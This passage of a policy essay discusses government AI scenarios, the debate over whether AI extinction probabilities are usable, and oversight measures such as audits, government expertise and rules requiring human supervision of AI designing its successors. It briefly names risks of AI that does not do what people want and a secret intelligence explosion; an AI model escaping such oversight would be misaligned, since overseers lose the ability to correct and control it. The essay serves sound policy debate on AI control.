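| Open Frontier | The same | Wide use, many lost jobs, and harms that are hard to contain |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | An economic boom with people still involved in most work |
| Transformation Economy | The same | People lose their place in most tasks, and profits go abroad |
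| Take-Off | Beats experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Fast growth, widespread job losses and severe risks from AI that doesn't do what people want |

The method came from an earlier set of scenarios, which the office developed in 2023 with more than 70 experts. They took five uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each, which gives 2^5 = 32 combinations. They removed the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and voted for the five that seemed most varied and informative. Experts therefore chose the scenarios for their usefulness in testing plans. The office gives no probabilities, so Take-Off being one of five scenarios does not mean it has a 20% chance.

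An official is supposed to check how a policy would do in each scenario. Suppose a department plans a four-year programme to retrain office workers whose jobs AI has taken. The programme might be valuable in Transformation Economy but larger than needed in Slow Burn. In Take-Off, AI could take the new jobs before anyone had finished the course. The department might choose shorter courses that it could expand later, or pay people directly if job losses passed a certain level.

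This helps the department find weaknesses, but not decide how much to spend fixing them. If shorter courses cost more per person, someone has to decide whether Take-Off is likely enough to justify the expense. Leaving out probabilities makes the scenarios acceptable to officials who disagree about timelines, but it also leaves that decision to each department.

The British government's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, writes in the foreword that officials across government have used the earlier scenarios to test policies. She gives no example of a policy that changed as a result, and there seems to be no public record of one, though departments may just not announce such changes. There is therefore evidence that officials use the scenarios, but not that doing so improves their decisions.

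### Are the probabilities too poor to use?

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. They would approve of leaving such estimates out.

An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of past crashes. An astronomer can estimate the risk of an asteroid impact from physics. Nobody has past cases of extinction by AI or a tested theory of it, so only personal judgement is left. Forecasters usually earn trust through their record, but a record shows very little about rare events. Suppose a forecaster keeps giving a 1% chance to events whose true chance is one in 10,000. Under a common scoring rule, which squares the error, this hundredfold exaggeration costs an average of just

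(0.01 − 0.0001)² ≈ 0.0001

points per question, on a scale from 0 to 1. Nobody would notice it. In a 2022 tournament that brought together forecasters and specialists, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Months of discussion did little to bring them together.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a democratic government owes people a justification for restricting what they may do, and that a number reasonable people can reject isn't a good justification. They prefer policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk turned out to be negligible.

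Scott Alexander had defended such probabilities a few months earlier. He argued that a number expresses a belief more clearly than "unlikely" or "quite possible", and that good forecasters are well calibrated even on events that have never happened. He is right that numbers are clearer, but the forecasters' record is less helpful for judging extinction estimates, because it comes from questions whose outcomes became known.

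A stronger reply is that governments' decisions imply an estimate even if they refuse to write one down. If a restriction would be worthwhile at any probability above 1%, a government that rejects it is acting as if the probability were lower. The disagreement between 3% and 0.38% matters only for measures whose break-even probability falls between those figures. A measure that breaks even at 0.1% is worthwhile on either estimate, and one that needs 10% isn't worthwhile on either. Some large and restrictive policies may fall in between, and for those Narayanan and Kapoor's warning deserves a lot of weight.

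Their objection is also weaker for forecasts of AI capabilities, because these get tested. Greenblatt expected a much smaller speed-up in AI research this year and, Rodriguez reports, now says he was seriously wrong. Nobody can correct an extinction forecast that way. A rule tied to a capability can rely on forecasts people can check, although somebody still has to judge how dangerous the capability would be.

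### Measures that both sides support

In November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and members of the AI 2027 team published a joint statement in the magazine *Asterisk*. They still disagreed about how soon very powerful AI would arrive, but they agreed that nobody had solved the problem of making AI reliably do what people want. They also agreed that if AI more capable than people at nearly everything came soon, it would not be a normal technology.

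Both sides also agreed that AI companies should be more open about their work, report on it and accept audits. They thought governments should build enough expertise to follow the industry and should watch for a secret intelligence explosion inside a company. They opposed letting AI make important decisions or control critical systems, and thought that spreading the benefits of AI through the economy was generally good.

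If transformative AI comes late, these measures may be nearly enough for now. They require few resources and would produce evidence that both sides want. They look much less adequate if AI starts to run its own research in 2027.

METR's study was a kind of trial of the first measure. Four researchers took 11 weeks to find that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, and the public learned the result but not most of the reasons for it. That is impressive for an audit without legal powers. But METR could publish only what Anthropic allowed, and nobody had agreed what any government would do with the result. An audit also takes up much of the time available if the pace is doubling, and it works only on companies that let the auditors in.

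Government expertise takes longer to build, since a ministry can't hire and train dozens of specialists in a few months. A team that starts now would probably understand the problem by 2028, which is useful on most timelines but not on the AI 2027 group's.

Keeping AI out of critical decisions would do more if it applied to AI research. Rodriguez reports that by August Claude was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research work from start to finish, with people supervising. Anthropic has told investors that it doesn't currently expect to be able to let Claude design its successors safely without meaningful human oversight. A binding rule requiring such oversight might slow an intelligence explosion considerably. It would also burden the companies far more than publishing reports does. The two camps would first have to agree on how much supervision is meaningful, since one person nominally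 overseeing 10,000 AI agents would satisfy a carelessly written rule.

Kokotajlo and Lifland now want an industry-wide pause or a substantial slowdown, which the joint statement doesn't include. An if-then rule could narrow the gap. Governments could agree that if two independent audits find that AI has doubled the pace of progress at leading companies, those companies must keep people in charge of designing new models until they can show that it is safe to stop doing so. Someone who believes AI is a normal technology should expect this rule to apply rarely, if ever, but would have good reason to ask who does the audits. On the present evidence, one competent analyst estimates that AI has multiplied the pace of progress by 1.9, and another estimates 1.4.
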